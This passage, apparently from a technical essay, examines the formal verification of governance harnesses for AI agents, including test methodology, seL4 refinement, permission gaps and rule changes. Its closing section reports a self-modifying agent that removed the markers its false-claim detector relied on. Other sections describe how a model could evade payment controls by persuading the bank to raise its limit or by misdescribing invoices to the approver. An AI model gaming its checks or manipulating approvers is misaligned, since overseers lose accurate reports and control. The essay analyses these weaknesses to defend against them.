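- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

These figures come from only three systems, all research prototypes, so they do not give a general defect rate. They are consistent with seL4's record, in which the defects appeared in code and assumptions that the proof does not cover.

Several of the bugs were translation errors. In one system, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the item it requested, which caused later requests to return wrong values. A payment harness could have the same weakness. Suppose the model replies with "1" on one line and "4" on the next. If the harness checks the first line but forwards the whole reply to banking software that reads the last line, the harness approves a payment of 1 unit and the software pays 4.

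In another system, the servers accepted duplicate network packets and could overwrite a newer update by applying an old one again. If the payment harness approves a payment of 3 units at a balance of 5 and the bank receives the order twice, the balance falls to −1.

Two copies of the harness could cause the same overdraft. Both read a balance of 5, both approve 3 units, and together they pay 6. Each copy applies the rule a ≤ b − 2 correctly, but the proof assumed that no other payment would occur between the check and the payment. McCann likewise models governance as a sequence of decisions and leaves concurrent systems to future work. To prevent this overdraft, each copy can hold a lock on the account from when it reads the balance until the bank has confirmed the payment.

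A specification can also omit a requirement that everybody took for granted. The specification of one system in the study did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, so a server that sometimes carried out a request twice could still have a valid proof. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications and proving properties of them. The account's owner could list a few runs that the rule should permit and a few that it should forbid, and check whether the rule handles each one correctly.

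The verification tools also need testing, because two of the three tool bugs could make a verifier accept an incorrect program. One of them could do so when the operating system interrupted the verifier with a signal.

### How McCann tested the running system

To connect his proofs to Mashin's software, McCann wrote a more concrete specification in Rocq. It covers trust levels, permissions and the log, whose entries are linked by hashes so that later changes show. He also translated it into a 148-line reference interpreter in Elixir, which serves only for tests. A program then generated random directives, trust levels and sets of permissions to test seven properties:

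1. The specification and the runtime agree on whether to permit each directive.
2. A higher trust level never removes a permission.
3. The system never refuses directives that only record or announce events.
4. Identical inputs produce identical hashes.
5. A refused directive stops the rest of the sequence.
6. Code at the two trust levels "system" and "stdlib" may issue every directive.
7. The table of required permissions covers every type of directive.

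Each property was tested on at least 10,000 random inputs. McCann added 36 conformance tests, each checking that the software has a property proved in one Rocq theorem.

On the 188th random input, the specification permitted a directive to run a command, but the runtime rejected it. The interpreter required a permission called `compute.exec`, but the system's tree of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. The unit tests had missed the fault because each part worked correctly alone. McCann added the missing entry, and all 43 tests then passed.

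The fault made the system too strict, so it had not allowed anything forbidden. The repair let some programs run commands, which is correct only if the specification should have permitted it. Comparing the system with its specification can show that they disagree, but someone still has to decide which one is wrong.

Finding the fault so quickly is evidence that the method works. The absence of later disagreements is weaker evidence. If 10,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the two programs disagree on fewer than 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way. A fault that affects one input in a million would escape 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and an attacker could search for that input. Several of the properties, such as the second, concern one program's behaviour rather than agreement between two, so the figure of 70,000 inputs without a disagreement probably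 overstates the number of comparisons. None of the seven properties covers complete mediation.

McCann's paper is inconsistent about what the tests examined. McCann first describes them as comparing the specification with the production runtime, but writes in the limitations section that they compared the Rocq model with a reference interpreter, "not the BEAM runtime directly". The permission fault suggests that the tests ran at least some production code, because the incomplete tree belonged to the production system. If so, the evidence has two parts: a translation from Rocq to the reference interpreter, and random tests comparing that interpreter with the runtime. Anyone relying on the result should check which functions the test code calls.

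The proved link between the concrete specification and gov_safe, McCann's safety predicate, is also weaker than it looks. The theorem is that if the specification permits a directive, the governed handling of that directive satisfies gov_safe. But McCann's main safety theorem already establishes this for every directive, permitted or not, so the link would hold even for a specification that permitted everything.

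### What seL4 proved

McCann says his evidence meets "the same evidentiary standard" as seL4's published claims, and describes seL4 as a Haskell specification tested against C code. In *Effect-Transparent Governance*, he also compares his trusted base to seL4's and says that testing bridges the gap between the proof and the deployed system.

This understates what the seL4 team did. As Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain in *seL4*, the Haskell program was a prototype. Software translated it into Isabelle, where it became a detailed executable specification. The team then proved that this specification follows a shorter abstract one, and that the C code follows the executable one. Both are refinement proofs. In outline, if R(s, σ) means that the concrete state s corresponds to the abstract state σ, one has to show

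R(s, σ) ∧ step_C(s, s′) → ∃σ′. (step_A(σ, σ′) ∧ R(s′, σ′))

Whenever the concrete and abstract states correspond and the concrete program takes a step, the abstract specification can take a step that makes them correspond again. Since this holds for every step, the C code can never do anything the abstract specification excludes. The proof allows user programs to change any memory they can access, so it covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs, much as a proof "for every oracle" covers every model.

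By the project's own count, verification found 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed before it began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. Random testing might have found more defects than ordinary use did, but Klein and colleagues report that typing errors were surprisingly common even in the executable specification, which they had tested fairly well.

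*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by the same team (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), describes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code. This proof removes the compiler from the trusted base on the processors it covers.

McCann claims less in other places, where he says that his work is not full verification and that his theorems are not guarantees about compiled programs. Part of Mashin's runtime is code that Rocq generated from proved definitions, which is better evidence for that part than random tests. The translation to OCaml, the bridge to the BEAM, the BEAM itself and the operating system remain in the trusted base. His evidence resembles what a project might have before proving its implementation correct, so calling it the standard of seL4 is misleading.

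### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose that all five assumptions hold and the rule is the one the owner wrote. If the rule judges each action separately, it can still permit harmful combinations. An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email may leak the file, while an agent that sends the email first and then reads the file cannot have leaked it in that email. A rule about single actions cannot distinguish the two runs:

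1. To permit the harmless run, the rule must permit both the reading and the sending.
2. Since it judges each action without regard to what came before, it then permits both in either order.
3. It therefore permits the leak as well.

The checks in McCann's policy language refer to a directive's type, trust level and permissions, so they cannot forbid a harmful sequence such as reading a file and then sending it. A monitor can forbid that sequence by recording that the agent has read the file, and labels like those in LLMbda can track the data itself. Both methods work only within their own records. If one agent reads the file and leaves a copy in a shared folder, and a second agent with a separate monitor sends the copy, neither monitor detects a forbidden sequence.

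### Harm in what an action carries

A permission such as "may send email" controls whether the agent can send a message, and a list of approved recipients controls who can receive it. Neither restricts what a recipient does after reading the message.

For the payment account, this can undermine the proof itself. The proof relies on the bank debiting at most 2 units a round. If the model is allowed to email the bank, it could send a request to raise that limit to 3, and the bank might agree. The email would comply with every rule about payments. With a balance of 2, a debit of 3 would then overdraw the account even if the harness had refused every proposal. The owner has to keep the model from changing the bank's terms, for instance by having the bank accept such requests only from the owner.

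Approval by a person has a similar weakness. Metere's guarantee does not cover harm that results when someone tricks or pressures an operator into approving a request. If the model describes a fraudulent invoice as routine and the owner approves it, the run still satisfies the rule that every payment needs its own approval. The harness can reduce this risk by showing the owner the original invoice next to the model's description.

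A model can do harm through an ordinary reply, for example by revealing a secret to the user. Metere's theorem about permitted capabilities holds trivially in this case because the model uses no tool. He leaves such cases to a scanner that looks for sensitive data, but the scanner is a guard on text, and for some policies no guard can be exact.

### Replacing the model

Theorems that hold for every oracle survive a change of language model, while results that rely on measurements of the old model do not.

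| Result | After a change of model | After a change of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every governed program satisfies gov_safe | Still holds | Still holds, whatever the new rule is |
| The balance never falls below zero | Still holds | Needs a proof about the new rule |
| Secret data does not affect public results in LLMbda | Still holds | Still holds if the language and the labels on the sources stay the same |
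| A shield keeps the account in its safe set | Still holds | The owner has to compute the shield again |
| An affordable invoice is still unpaid after three rounds with probability at most 0.1% | Needs new measurements of the model | Needs a new proof, and new measurements if the prompts change |

The surviving theorems still depend on the deployment assumptions, which a new model can break. Suppose the old model could only return text, but the new one can search the web from its provider's servers before it replies. Those searches have outside effects and never pass through the harness. The theorem "for every oracle" covers anything the new model might return, but not what it does before returning it. The owner should therefore check what else the new service can do besides answer before swapping models.

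### Changing the rules

The theorem about gov_safe holds for every policy, so it still applies after any policy change, but it provides no evidence that the new policy is good.

The balance theorem depends on the rule. No rule looser than a ≤ b − 2 is safe, but a stricter one is easy to deal with. Since refusing is safe from any balance of 2 or more, one only has to show

∀a. ∀b ≥ 2. (new(a, b) → a ≤ b − 2)

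where new(a, b) means that the new rule permits a payment of a at a balance of b. With five amounts and nine balances, that is 45 cases, which the harness can check itself before adopting the rule.

A policy change can also be unsafe because of when it takes effect. Suppose the largest debit and the credit both rise from 2 units to 3. The rule a ≤ b − 3 is then safe, provided the account holds at least 3 units. If the change takes effect at a balance of 2, the bank can debit 3 before the credit arrives, and the account is overdrawn even though both the old and new rules were correct. A proof therefore has to show both that the new rule keeps the system safe when it starts in certain states and that the system is in one of those states when it switches. McCann lists a Rocq module with 44 proofs about policy changes, including returning to an earlier policy, but his paper does not state the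 theorems.

Changes to the checking code can require much more work than changes to a rule. Klein and colleagues found that proofs took little work to repair after small, local optimisations. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. But adding single-use permissions, which changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

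Metere's framework automatically repeats its script analysis, type check and search for counter-examples each time the system starts. If a result no longer matches the evidence supplied with a skill, the skill loses its verified status. This catches changes made since the last start, but not a change that a component makes to its own checks during a run.

### Agents that change themselves after tests

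Self-modifying agents in current research mostly do not use proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites its own code and judges each new version by its score on programming tasks. It is named after an older, theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang and colleagues argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Their system raised its score on one set of real programming problems from 20% to 50%, an improvement that no available proof method could have produced.

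Tests are a reasonable way to find a more capable agent, because a proof would need an exact definition of a good programmer and nobody has one, but they are a poor way to decide whether an agent may change its own limits. In one experiment, researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One version removed the markers that the detector needed, so the detector reported no false claims although the problem remained. The time-limited score in Moser and colleagues' study of update gates can mislead in a similar way.

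The owner of the payment account could accept updates to some parts based on test results and require proofs for others. The model could rewrite its own prompts and the code that reads invoices, and the owner could keep whichever version pays the most invoices on time. The rule, the code that applies it, the bank credentials and the log would have to be on a machine that the model cannot write to. Any change to these would need a new proof, or at least the owner's approval, however well the new version scored in tests.
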